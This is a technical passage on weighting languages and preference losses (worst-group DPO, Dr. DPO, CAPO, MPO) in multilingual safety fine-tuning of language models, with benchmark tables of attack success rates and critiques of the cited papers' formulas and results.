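Here $L_t$ is the average loss on the examples in language $t$. If developers don't choose the weights, the way their code averages the loss determines them.

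### Default weights

An invented data set has 10,000 English examples, 1,000 Korean ones and 100 Swahili ones. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually cut words into more pieces in languages with less training text, so the average answer in this example has 50 tokens in English and 100 in both Korean and Swahili. The table shows the percentage weight each language gets under three ways of averaging. $n_t$ is the number of examples in language $t$, $\ell_t$ is its average number of tokens per answer and $K$ is the number of languages.

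| Average taken over | Weight proportional to | English | Korean | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | $n_t$ | 90.1 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| Tokens | $n_t \ell_t$ | 82.0 | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| Languages | $1/K$ | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

SFT code often averages the loss over tokens, which gives more weight to languages that need more tokens to say the same thing. DPO has one loss term per preference pair, so its code normally averages over examples. Developers who want to average by language have to add code that first computes a separate average for each language.

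Token counts can have a large effect. Liao, Chen and Ji (2026), in *When the Weakest Language Keeps Moving*, split 23,040 characters of text in each of three languages into bytes, the units in which computers store text. English and Dutch came to about 23,000 bytes each and Chinese to 66,228. If a model takes bytes as input and its loss averages over them, Chinese gets about 59% of the weight. Some of the extra weight is reasonable, since a Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter.

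A developer can give Swahili more weight by multiplying the loss on each Swahili example or by sampling those examples more often. Both methods give the same update on average, but *Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) reports that sampling works better in practice. One likely reason is that a rare example with a large multiplier causes a sudden jump in the model's parameters.

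The timing of the weights also matters. Rukhovich and colleagues pretrained a small model on equal amounts of English and Russian, then gave it 4,000 steps with more of one language and 4,000 with more of the other. Both orders used the same total amount of text in each language, but the model generally ended up better at the language it saw more of in the second phase. The differences were small, at most about 0.035 in the runs they tabulate, on losses of around 3. Still, this result is a reason to give low-resource languages more of their weight towards the end of training.

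### Temperature sampling

Averaging over examples almost ignores Swahili, while equal weights put a third of the training on 100 examples. Temperature sampling is a compromise between the two. It draws language $t$ with probability

$$p_t = \frac{n_t^{1/T}}{\sum_s n_s^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ samples each language in proportion to its number of examples, and a very high temperature samples all languages almost equally often. The table applies the formula to the same data set for 11,100 draws, the same as the total number of examples.

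| Temperature | English (%) | Korean (%) | Swahili (%) | Draws per Swahili example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 70.6 | 22.3 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 5 | 49.3 | 31.1 | 19.6 | 22 |
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 37 |

At $T = 5$, the model trains on each Swahili example about 22 times and on only about half of the English examples. It may memorise the 100 Swahili prompts and their refusals without learning to recognise a harmful request in Swahili. Any translation error in these examples is also repeated about 22 times, so it can do more harm.

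Pretraining shows the limits of repeating data. In *XDoGE*, Lacunza, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025) trained small models on six languages and repeated the Galician text up to 450 times. When they continued training an existing 2-billion-parameter model with equal weights for each language, its scores in most languages fell significantly after 40,000 to 60,000 steps. Safety training is much shorter, but its data sets are also much smaller. Paraphrases of the same requests, such as those in MSafeTemp, are a better way to fill a language's share than exact copies.

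### Safety data for Zulu and Gaelic

*Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that low-resource languages need more weight in safety training. Aya is an open 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions in 101 languages. To make it safer, the team gave an early version harmful prompts and an instruction to refuse them, translated into each language. They then trained the final model to give the same answers without the instruction. This safety data made up either 0.5% or 3% of the fine-tuning mixture. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to 120 test prompts per language, as judged by GPT-4. The last column gives the rate for the early version with the safety instruction.

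| Language | No safety data | 0.5% safety data | 3% safety data | Early version with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Chinese | 76 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Arabic | 82 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Italian | 93 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Hindi | 82 | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| Ukrainian | 88 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Hebrew | 89 | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Thai | 88 | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| Bengali | 88 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Zulu | 65 | 26 | 3 | 14 |
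| Scottish Gaelic | 71 | 31 | 10 | 28 |

With 0.5% safety data, English was down to 4%, but Zulu and Gaelic were still at 26% and 31%. Raising the share to 3% brought Zulu level with Arabic and Italian. The rise in Hindi from 10% to 13% is about four prompts, so it could easily be chance.

The team raised the share of safety data in all languages together, so the study did not test language weights. English, Ukrainian and Italian had little left to gain, so raising the share for Zulu and Gaelic alone might give most of the benefit with a smaller amount of repetitive refusal data in the mixture, but the team did not try this.

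The last column suggests that weights can't make up for bad training data. Even with the safety instruction, the early version gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of the test prompts in Gaelic and Hindi. The team filtered its training answers only for length and repetition, so some of the "refusals" in those languages were probably harmful answers. Giving such data more weight trains the model more strongly to produce harmful answers. Gaelic and Hindi also had the most harmful answers after training.

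### The worst-group objective

Fixed weights require a developer to guess before training which languages will need help. Monitoring the average over languages during training is also unreliable, because it can hide a language that is getting worse. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* reports that SFT cut Qwen-3-8B's average attack success rate on MultiJail from 21.7% to 17.1%, while the rate in Javanese rose from 19.7% to 35.9%.

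The worst-group objective replaces the average with the largest loss in any language:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_t\ L_t(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta\ \max_{w}\ \sum_t w_t\, L_t(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because the weights add up to 1, so the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the language with the highest loss. The right-hand side is more useful in practice because it lets training shift weight towards the worst language while updating the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss.

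Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied this idea to DPO. They abbreviate their method to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with the reinforcement-learning method of the same name. Their groups are groups of people with different preferences. With languages as the groups, each training step would go as follows:

1. Draw a preference pair at random from the whole data set and compute its DPO loss, $l$. Call its language $g$.
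2. Multiply that language's weight by $\exp(\eta\, l\, N / n_g)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size and $N$ is the total number of pairs.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model on this pair, with the gradient multiplied by $w_g N / n_g$.

The factor $N/n_g$ compensates for small languages appearing less often, but it also makes training noisy when a group is small. In the data set above, it is 1.11 for English and 111 for Swahili, so a single Swahili pair can change both the weights and the model substantially.

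This example shows how the weights change when all three languages get one update per round, with $\eta = 1$ and no correction for size. The losses are invented, and the weights are percentages.

| Round | Loss: English | Loss: Korean | Loss: Swahili | Weight: English | Weight: Korean | Weight: Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 23 | 31 | 46 |
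| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 15 | 26 | 59 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 13 | 31 | 56 |

In round 3, Swahili has improved and Korean now has the highest loss, but Swahili still has the largest weight because repeated multiplication makes each weight depend on the total of a language's past losses. If the losses stayed at their round 3 values, Korean's weight would take three more rounds to catch up with Swahili's. A larger step size makes the weights respond faster but also fluctuate more.

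Ramesh and colleagues prove that the method approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The proof requires a convex loss, which has no suboptimal local minima where training can get stuck. The loss is convex if one trains only the last layer of a language model, but not if one trains the whole model.

The main experiment trained Gemma 2B on survey questions that people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan had answered differently. In each preference pair, the preferred answer was the most popular one in a given country, and the rejected answer was a random alternative. The team used IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. Averaged over five runs, the worst-group version of IPO lowered the highest loss of any country, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the differences between countries, compared with ordinary IPO.

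The method inherits a drawback for safety from DPO. The initial loss is the same in every language, so it can't be used to identify which languages need more weight. After that, the weights favour languages in which the model improves slowly. IPO's initial losses are also equal, yet in the survey experiment the extra weight went to the two countries on which the model had begun with the lowest accuracy. Slow improvement and poor initial performance may often go together, but SimPO's loss would measure poor initial performance directly.

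Ramesh and colleagues also tried small artificial problems, which help to show when adaptive weights are useful. When the groups differed mainly in size, fixed weights that corrected for size came fairly close to the adaptive ones. When the groups were equally large but some were harder to learn, correcting for size did nothing and adaptive weights helped. Ramesh and colleagues see no significant advantage over the ordinary losses when groups are equal in both size and difficulty. They also warn that focusing on the worst-performing group can lower average performance, and they offer a version with a setting that controls the trade-off between worst-group and average performance.

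### High losses from bad translations

A language can have a high loss because the model is unsafe in it or because its training data is bad. The worst-group objective treats both cases alike. Take the earlier example of a language in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the preference pairs have their better and worse answers swapped. If the pairs are otherwise alike, the lowest average DPO loss that any model can reach is

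$$L_{\min} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\log\varepsilon$$

With 2% of pairs swapped, this is about 0.10. With 30% swapped, it is 0.61, not much better than the 0.69 at the start.

Suppose 30% of the Swahili pairs are swapped, compared with 2% of the Korean pairs. Once the Swahili loss reaches 0.61, more training on Swahili achieves nothing, but its weight keeps growing because its loss is still the highest. Korean could improve a great deal, but its loss does not count towards the objective unless it rises above 0.61. Most of the training therefore goes to the language with the worst data.

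Tokenisation also makes losses hard to compare between languages. When a tokeniser cuts a word into many pieces, the later pieces are often easy to predict, which lowers the average loss per token. In SFT, a language may therefore have the highest loss per token just because its tokens are longer.

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, which is the loss that another model reaches on the same data:

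$$\min_\theta\ \max_t\ \big[L_t(\theta) - L_t(\theta_{\text{base}})\big]$$

Lacunza and colleagues describe DoReMi, a pretraining method that first trains a reference model, then uses a second small model to find weights that reduce the excess loss over that reference, and finally trains a large model with those weights. Suppose the Swahili loss is 0.63 against a baseline of 0.61, and the Korean loss is 0.45 against a baseline of 0.15. Swahili has the higher loss, but Korean gets more weight because its excess loss is higher (0.30 against 0.02). Subtracting the baseline also removes much of the effect of the tokeniser, provided both models use the same one.

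A baseline model may do badly in Swahili because it hardly knows the language. Its loss is then high even on perfect data, and subtracting that loss hides a gap that training could have closed. Like Shen and colleagues' experiment, a baseline can't distinguish bad translations from a weak grasp of the language. A small set of hand-checked pairs in each language would help, because a high loss on those pairs would suggest a weak grasp of the language. However, the developer would still need better training data before extra weight on that language helped much.

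### Weighting individual pairs

Weights can also apply to single preference pairs, which makes it possible to discount the bad translations within a language and keep the good ones. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose a loss called Dr. DPO for data with swapped pairs. With $m$ as the scaled margin inside DPO's sigmoid, it is

$$L_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\Big]$$

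where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs and $\beta'$ controls how strongly the loss discounts doubtful ones. The gradient weight of a pair is proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\,\sigma(-m)$. The second factor is DPO's own weight. The first works against it, because it is small for the pairs that the model gets wrong. With $\beta' = 1$, a pair to which the model gives $\sigma(m) = 0.1$ has a weight of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for an undecided pair. In ordinary DPO the two weights would be 0.9 and 0.5.

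Dr. DPO and the worst-group objective both come from distributionally robust optimisation, but Dr. DPO moves weight away from high losses because the labels may be wrong, while the worst-group objective moves weight towards them because the model may be wrong. Either could explain a high loss on a Swahili pair. A developer could use the worst-group objective to weight languages and Dr. DPO to weight the pairs within each language, though this would not help if most of a language's pairs were bad. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of optimisation methods, likewise lists systematically wrong labels among the limits of robust forms of DPO.

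CAPO (confidence-aware preference optimisation) is designed for multilingual data in particular. Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, argue that the difference between two rewards is a poor measure of how strong a preference is. Rewards of 5 and 4 differ by as much as rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, but the ratio is far larger in the second case. They also point out that languages with more tokens per sentence have different reward differences for similar content. Their loss drops the reference model and adds a ratio:

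$$L_{\text{CAPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] + \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The paper describes the ratio as scaling the loss by the model's confidence in each pair, so that clear preferences count for more and doubtful ones for less, but the formula adds the ratio inside the sigmoid instead of multiplying the loss by it. A more serious problem is that the ratio falls as the better answer becomes more likely, when it should rise. The example uses positive rewards of 5 and 4, but log-probabilities are negative, which reverses the effect.

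In the worked example of DPO, the ratio drops from 0.83 (−40 divided by −48) to 0.69 (−36 divided by −52) as the model gets safer. With the paper's settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 2$, the first term in the sigmoid rises by 0.8 and the second falls by 0.28, so the loss still falls, but more slowly. If the worse answer had a log-probability above −20, as a short answer might, the gradient would push the better answer's probability down.

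The ratio is usually near 1, so the extra term mostly adds about 2 inside the sigmoid. In the example, it cuts the pair's initial gradient weight from 0.31 to 0.08. The term is roughly the reverse of SimPO's margin $\gamma$, and it explains why CAPO's training loss is lower than DPO's from the first step. The paper presents this lower loss as an advantage.

Pokharel and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 pairs of machine translations from English, 100 for each of eight languages. In each pair, the better answer was a translation corrected by a person and the worse one was the raw machine output. On a multilingual conversation test scored from 1 to 10, CAPO averaged 7.40, against 7.09 for DPO and 7.03 for the model before this training. CAPO also ranked held-out pairs correctly 16% more often than DPO, but this comparison favours CAPO because it uses the model's own log-probabilities without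 a reference model, and DPO trains a different quantity. None of the training languages was as poorly resourced as Swahili, and the researchers did not test safety.

Some later methods use weights of other kinds: MPO has one inside its gradient, and some forms of self-distillation weight single tokens.

### Adaptive weights in pretraining

Most of the direct evidence on adaptive language weights comes from pretraining, where the goal is to predict text. XDoGE, the method of Lacunza and colleagues, doesn't look for the worst language. It gives more weight to languages whose training also helps the others, which it measures by the alignment between gradients:

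$$W_t = \Big\langle \nabla L_t,\ \sum_s \nabla L_s \Big\rangle$$

This inner product is large when a step that lowers the loss in language $t$ also lowers the total loss over all languages. The method multiplies each weight by an exponential of $W_t$ and then rescales the weights, much as the worst-group update does. It finds the weights by training a small proxy model, then uses them to train a larger model.

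The researchers used English, Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan, Galician and Basque, with two sources of text per language. Without a lower limit on the weights, Basque took up to 50% of the total, and some sources fell to nearly zero early on and could not recover because the proxy model was then trained on too little of their text to learn anything. A minimum of 2% per source solved this, and the largest proxy model then gave every language between 14% and 19%, close to the 16.7% of equal weights.

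The gains over equal weights were small, as expected. When the 2-billion-parameter model was trained further, its average score was 45.19 with XDoGE's weights and 44.89 with equal weights, compared with 44.95 before the further training. The difference was statistically significant, and the decline from repeated text also began later. Among models trained from scratch, the same set of weights did better than equal weights at two sizes and worse at the largest.

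Liao and colleagues did follow the weakest language. Their method, ARMOR-DP, trains very small models on English, Dutch and Chinese, and regularly measures the loss in each on separate validation text. With their final settings, a language's target share is

$$q_t \propto \left(\frac{L_t}{\bar{L}}\right)^{4} e^{-p_t}$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average loss and $p_t$ is the language's current share. The new share is halfway between the current one and the target, within limits of 18% and 50%. If all three languages start with equal shares and one has a loss 10% above the average while the others are 5% below it, its target is 47% and its share rises from 33% to 40%. Unlike the worst-group update, this rule uses current losses instead of accumulated ones, so it reacts faster when a different language falls behind.

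The weakest language changed often during training. It was typically Dutch at first, then Chinese, and then English once Chinese had received extra training. A fixed decision to favour Chinese therefore became outdated during the run. The table compares three sampling methods, averaged over three short runs. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest loss among the three languages.

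| Sampling | Average loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2.346 | 0.119 |
| Adaptive shares | 2.344 | 0.118 |
| Half Chinese throughout | 2.320 | 0.348 |

Adaptive shares did much better than a fixed preference for Chinese at keeping the gap between languages small, but no better than equal shares. In larger runs, a schedule that became adaptive halfway through had a gap of 0.079, compared with 0.495 for the fixed preference, and scored higher on benchmarks. No run used equal shares at that size, so the result doesn't show that adapting was necessary.

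Two simpler changes seem to account for much of the improvement. Switching the model's units from characters to bytes cut the gap from 1.858 to 0.185, with no change in the weights. Liao and colleagues also found that a weighted loss can even out the languages just because it averages by language instead of by token, even when the weights are weak. Any test of adaptive weights should therefore use averaging by language as its baseline, because otherwise the adaptive method may get credit for an improvement that this one-line code change would have produced.

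### The missing test in safety training

There seems to be no published test of a worst-language objective in safety training, although the literature is growing quickly and one may exist. The pretraining results may not carry over to safety training, because a model needs a lot of Basque text to learn to predict Basque but may need only a few examples to start refusing harmful requests in a language it already understands.

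The training experiments by Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that exact weights may matter less when a data set covers many languages well. Nearly all of their templates passed the quality checks, so each of the 44 languages had almost the same number. SFT followed by DPO on this data reduced Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on the multilingual HarmBench prompts from 15.9% to 2.0%, and Olmo-3-7B's from 21.5% to 2.9%. Languages absent from the training data improved almost as much as those in it. The team did not compare language weights, so some languages might have improved further with more weight.

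A direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train the same model on the same uneven set of preference pairs in three ways, weighting by example, weighting languages equally, and weighting towards the worst language, then compare the attack success rate in the worst language as well as the average. They would need to count invalid answers separately, because repeating a few noisy Swahili examples many times could produce a model that writes nonsense in Swahili.

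## Copying the strongest language's preference for safe answers

Giving a low-resource language extra weight helps little if the data in that language is bad. Multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies less on that data. It measures how strongly a model prefers the safe answer to the unsafe one in English, then trains the model to prefer the safe answer just as strongly when the prompt and both answers are in Swahili.

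### The link between the reward gap and attack success

The method started from the measurements on 100 translated questions described earlier. Llama 3.1 had a reward gap of 1.58 and an attack success rate of 9% in English, compared with 0.05 and 57% in Swahili. The table gives the same measurements for the other two models.

| Language | Gemma 2: gap | Gemma 2: ASR (%) | Qwen2.5: gap | Qwen2.5: ASR (%) |
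|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.32 | 0 | 1.87 | 13 |
| Arabic | 0.76 | 4 | 0.78 | 20 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 9 | 1.81 | 9 |
| Korean | 0.44 | 14 | 0.69 | 21 |
| Bengali | 0.42 | 24 | 0.14 | 69 |
| Swahili | 0.41 | 26 | 0.20 | 98 |

Qwen2.5 is strong in both Chinese and English. In Chinese, its gap is five times Llama's (1.81 against 0.36), and its ASR is 9% against Llama's 22%. The gap therefore depends on how well a model handles Chinese, not just on the Chinese text or its translation.

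The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. In Gemma 2, the order of the six languages by gap is the reverse of their order by ASR, which would happen by luck once in 720 times. In each of the other models, only neighbouring languages are out of order. But six languages are still weak evidence that the gap makes a model safe. A model that is poor at Swahili may assign both answers about the same low probability, which gives a gap near zero. It will also write a lot of irrelevant text, which Zhao and colleagues count as a failure. The correlation would then appear even if the gap had no effect on refusals.

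The English gap may also be inflated. In the MPO training data, the safe English answer is a refusal that the model wrote itself, while the Swahili one is Google's translation of it. A model tends to assign high probability to its own wording. The average English gap in that data is 1.58, the same as in the measurements above, so those measurements probably used the same pairs.

The link also depends on how one measures the gap. Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with DPO's implicit reward, using as the reference each model's version from before instruction and safety training. Llama's gap was then 27.0 in English and 32.2 in Bengali, even though Llama fails on 55% of the questions in Bengali. This version of the gap sums log-probabilities without dividing by length, so long unsafe answers can dominate it.

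### The loss

MPO's main term is the squared difference between two reward gaps:

$$L_{\text{gap}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\, RG^{t}_{\theta} - RG^{a}_{\text{ref}}\big)^2\Big]$$

$RG^t_\theta$ is the gap for the model being trained on a preference pair in target language $t$, and $RG^a_{\text{ref}}$ is the gap for the frozen reference model on the same pair in anchor language $a$. Both use the average log-probability per token, as in SimPO. Each prompt has its own target gap, so a question that the model refuses firmly in English gets a higher target in Swahili than one on which its English preference is weak.

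Zhao and colleagues describe $\beta$ as a factor that balances and stabilises training, but it also changes the gap that target languages are trained to reach, because the loss is zero when $RG^t = RG^a / \beta$. They used $\beta = 1$ for Llama and 1.5 for the other two models, so Gemma 2's target languages only had to reach two thirds of its English gap, or about 1.55 on average.

The second term keeps the model's processing of English close to what it was:

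$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert h^{a}_{\theta} - h^{a}_{\text{ref}} \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $h^a$ is the model's internal representation at the last token of the English prompt. The total loss is $L_{\text{gap}} + L_{\text{retain}}$. The main term, $L_{\text{gap}}$, is the general formula from the first section with the ordinary losses set to zero, which leaves only the penalty for disagreement with the anchor. The quantity $q$ is the reward gap.

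*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) had already used a squared difference to train a language model to reproduce the differences between a reward model's scores. These differences show how much better one answer is than another, which an ordinary preference pair does not record. MPO uses the model's own English preferences in place of the reward model.

### The gradient and a worked example

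To find the gradient, write the difference inside the square as $w = \beta RG^t_\theta - RG^a_{\text{ref}}$. The derivative of $w^2$ is $2w$ times the derivative of $w$. The English gap comes from a frozen model and doesn't change during training, so only the first part of $w$ contributes:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{gap}} = 2\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w\, \nabla_\theta RG^t_\theta\,\big]$$

$$\nabla_\theta RG^t_\theta = \frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w^t \mid x^t)}{|y_w^t|} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l^t \mid x^t)}{|y_l^t|}$$

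Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so a negative $w$ raises the gap, and a more negative $w$ raises it faster. The next table applies this to Llama with $\beta = 1$, treating each language's average gap as the gap of a single pair.

| Language | Gap | English gap | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.60 | 1.58 | −0.98 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 1.58 | −1.22 |
| Korean | 0.29 | 1.58 | −1.29 |
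| Swahili | 0.05 | 1.58 | −1.53 |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 1.58 | −1.54 |

From the first step, MPO gives more weight to languages with smaller gaps, whereas DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 for every pair in every language. As the Swahili gap grows, its weight moves towards zero. The weight is −0.58 at a gap of 1.00 and reaches zero at 1.58, where training on that pair stops.

If the Swahili gap overshoots to 1.80, the weight becomes +0.22 and training lowers the gap again. The appendix to the MPO paper incorrectly states that the model keeps or even enlarges a gap above the target, but a squared loss always pulls the gap back toward the target.

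The starting weights do not distinguish MPO from SimPO. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, one of the settings Zhao and colleagues tried, SimPO gives Swahili a weight of 0.71 and Arabic 0.45, a ratio of 1.58, which is almost the same as MPO's 1.56.

### Noisy pairs

A fixed target makes MPO less sensitive than DPO to preference pairs in the wrong order. Suppose again that translation swaps the better and worse answers in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the Swahili pairs, and that the pairs are otherwise alike, with an English gap of $g$. With $\beta = 1$, the correct pairs pull the model's gap towards $g$ and the swapped ones pull it towards $-g$. The squared loss is lowest at the weighted average:

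$$RG^t = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\, g$$

For $g = 1.58$, the gap settles at 1.26 with 10% of pairs swapped and at 0.63 with 30% swapped. The final gap is positive as long as fewer than half the pairs are swapped, wherever the model started. DPO can settle with the model still favouring the unsafe answer.

MPO can handle pairs whose "safe" and "unsafe" labels were already swapped in the English data. The model's English gap on such a pair will usually be negative, because the answer labelled "safe" is really the unsafe one. The Swahili target is then correctly negative too.

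Other translation errors do more damage. If Google Translate turns an unsafe answer into a harmless one, MPO still trains the model to prefer the refusal by the full amount measured on the original English answers. The model then learns to favour a refusal over harmless text.

### When the gap grows and refusals become rarer

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall even if the refusal becomes no more likely. In this invented example, two different outcomes bring the Swahili gap to the target.

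| | Safe answer, log-probability per token | Unsafe answer, log-probability per token | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.00 | −2.05 | 0.05 |
| Outcome A | −1.00 | −2.58 | 1.58 |
| Outcome B | −3.00 | −4.58 | 1.58 |

In outcome B, both answers become less likely, so the lost probability must have gone to other answers, which the loss doesn't measure. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and found that it can be severe. When they used DPO-type losses to train Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate on a test of such prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the problem to pairs whose two answers produce similar internal representations. Removing those pairs worked better than adding an SFT term.

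MPO's pairs contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, which should be easy to tell apart in English but may be harder to tell apart in Swahili. Zhao and colleagues plotted Llama's representations of safe and unsafe answers before training and found much more overlap in Swahili than in English. MPO separated the representations, and the model became better at refusing in Swahili, so displacement can't have been severe in that experiment. Displacement remains a risk for models that are even weaker in the target language.

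### The original experiment

Zhao and colleagues took 100 harmful questions from PKU-SafeRLHF. For each one, they used the model's own English refusal as the safe answer and took the unsafe one from the data set. They then used Google Translate to translate the questions and both answers into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, which made 700 pairs including the English originals. They used the same pairs to train with MPO and nine other methods, and tuned each method's settings.

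GPT-4o translated each answer into English and labelled it safe, unsafe or irrelevant. The table shows Llama's ASR on MultiJail, in per cent, for some of the methods. ORPO, the strongest of the nine alternatives, combines SFT on the safe answer with a preference term and needs no reference model.

| Training | English | Arabic | Chinese | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
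| None | 14.60 | 16.83 | 20.32 | 52.38 | 49.52 | 37.78 | 31.91 |
| SimPO | 9.21 | 7.30 | 8.25 | 30.48 | 40.63 | 42.22 | 23.02 |
| SFT | 12.70 | 8.57 | 9.84 | 31.43 | 31.75 | 39.37 | 22.28 |
| DPO | 6.35 | 2.54 | 3.17 | 15.87 | 22.86 | 37.14 | 14.65 |
| ORPO | 9.52 | 1.27 | 2.86 | 15.24 | 18.73 | 21.27 | 11.48 |
| MPO | 2.22 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 4.76 | 12.38 | 10.79 | 5.98 |

The MPO average appears to be an error, since the six figures in its row average 5.50. With either average, MPO's ASR is roughly half that of the best alternative. The advantage is clearest in Swahili. DPO cut Llama's average ASR by more than half but made almost no difference in Swahili, where the change from 37.78% to 37.14% is two prompts out of 315. Seven of the nine alternatives raised the Swahili ASR, and only ORPO lowered it meaningfully. These results fit the view that ordinary losses perform worst where translations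 are worst.

MPO also had the lowest average ASR on AdvBench-X, at 2.27%, compared with 3.51% for ORPO and 20.86% before training. On CSRT, a set of harmful prompts that each mix several languages, it cut the ASR from 18.10% to 1.59%, although none of the training prompts mixed languages.

Gemma 2 had less room to improve. MPO cut its average attack success rate on MultiJail from 10.95% to 6.77%, while ORPO cut it to 8.78%. With MPO, the rate in Bengali fell only from 20.32% to 16.51%. The Aya model also became safer in all seven languages tested. Its attack success rate on AdvBench-X in Arabic, for example, fell from 20.32% to 9.81%.

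The method helped Qwen2.5 little in Swahili, where its ASR fell only from 98.10% to 92.38%, while its average across languages fell from 37.62% to 30.32%. Zhao and colleagues explain that the model often writes text unrelated to the question in Bengali and Swahili, which they count as unsafe. Before training, it scored 2.37 out of 10 in Swahili on MT-Bench, a conversation test in which GPT-4o grades the answers, and a higher reward gap can't teach a model a language it doesn't know. Since the ASR counts both harmful and irrelevant answers, it's also unclear how much of the other models' improvement came from fewer harmful answers rather than fewer irrelevant ones.

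### How high the target should be

Several of the team's experiments on Llama replaced the English gap as the target, either with one constant for every prompt or with the gap of a different anchor language. The next table orders these runs by the target's average size. The averages for anchor languages come from the 100 translated questions, and the MT-Bench scores are averages over seven languages.

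| Target | Average size | MultiJail ASR (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 31.91 | 5.17 |
| Bengali gap | 0.04 | 58.20 | – |
| Swahili gap | 0.05 | 44.50 | – |
| Constant | 0.10 | 56.91 | 4.82 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 21.17 | 5.09 |
| Arabic gap | 0.60 | 16.99 | – |
| Constant | 1.00 | 7.20 | 4.99 |
| Constant | 1.58 | 5.13 | 5.17 |
| English gap (MPO) | 1.58 | 5.98 | 5.25 |
| Constant | 2.00 | 2.12 | 4.47 |
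| Constant | 5.00 | 3.23 | 4.69 |
| Constant | 10.00 | 2.43 | 4.16 |
| Constant | 20.00 | 3.39 | 4.65 |

These runs are much better evidence that the reward gap affects safety than the original correlation, because the researchers set the target themselves. Raising the target generally made the model safer, up to a target of about 2. Beyond that, safety stopped improving, and conversation scores stayed well below those of the untrained model.

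The average gap doesn't explain everything, however. Llama's average gap in Swahili was 0.05 before training, so a constant target of 0.1 should have raised it slightly, yet the ASR in Swahili rose from 37.78% to 85.08%. This may be because the constant also lowers the gap for every pair that started above 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that a separate target for each prompt works better than a single constant. A constant of 1.58 gave a slightly lower ASR and a slightly lower MT-Bench score than MPO, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The English gap may therefore be useful mainly because it provides a sensible value for the target. If so, a developer could simplify the method by measuring the average English gap once and using it for every pair.

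Similarly, English may work better than Arabic as the anchor language just because its gap is larger. The team argues that the English gap is a more reliable signal than the gaps of other languages, but using Arabic as the anchor gave about the result expected from a constant of 0.6.

Target size may also help explain SimPO's poor result. In SimPO, a pair's weight falls below one half once its gap exceeds $\gamma/\beta$, which was between 0.4 and 0.8 in the settings the team tried. SimPO's ASR was 23%, close to the 21% that MPO's loss gave with a constant of 0.5.

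Target size can't explain why Qwen2.5 had a lower ASR with Chinese as the anchor (30.32%) than with English (35.61%), because its average gaps in the two languages are almost equal. The Qwen2.5 figures reported above are from the Chinese-anchor run. With English as the anchor, four of the nine alternative methods did better than MPO. The gap is slightly larger in English, so choosing the anchor by gap size would also have led to the worse choice. The lower ASR in Chinese would have been a better guide. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* also includes runs with Chinese as the anchor for a later Qwen model, so English is not the automatic choice for every model.

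### The other parts of the loss

Further runs on Llama changed one part of MPO at a time.

| Version | MultiJail ASR (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.91 | 5.17 |
| MPO | 5.98 | 5.25 |
| Without the retention term | 4.87 | 4.86 |
| With a KL penalty | 42.06 | 5.32 |
| Without dividing by length | 45.13 | 5.41 |
| With the English gap not frozen | 64.66 | 5.15 |

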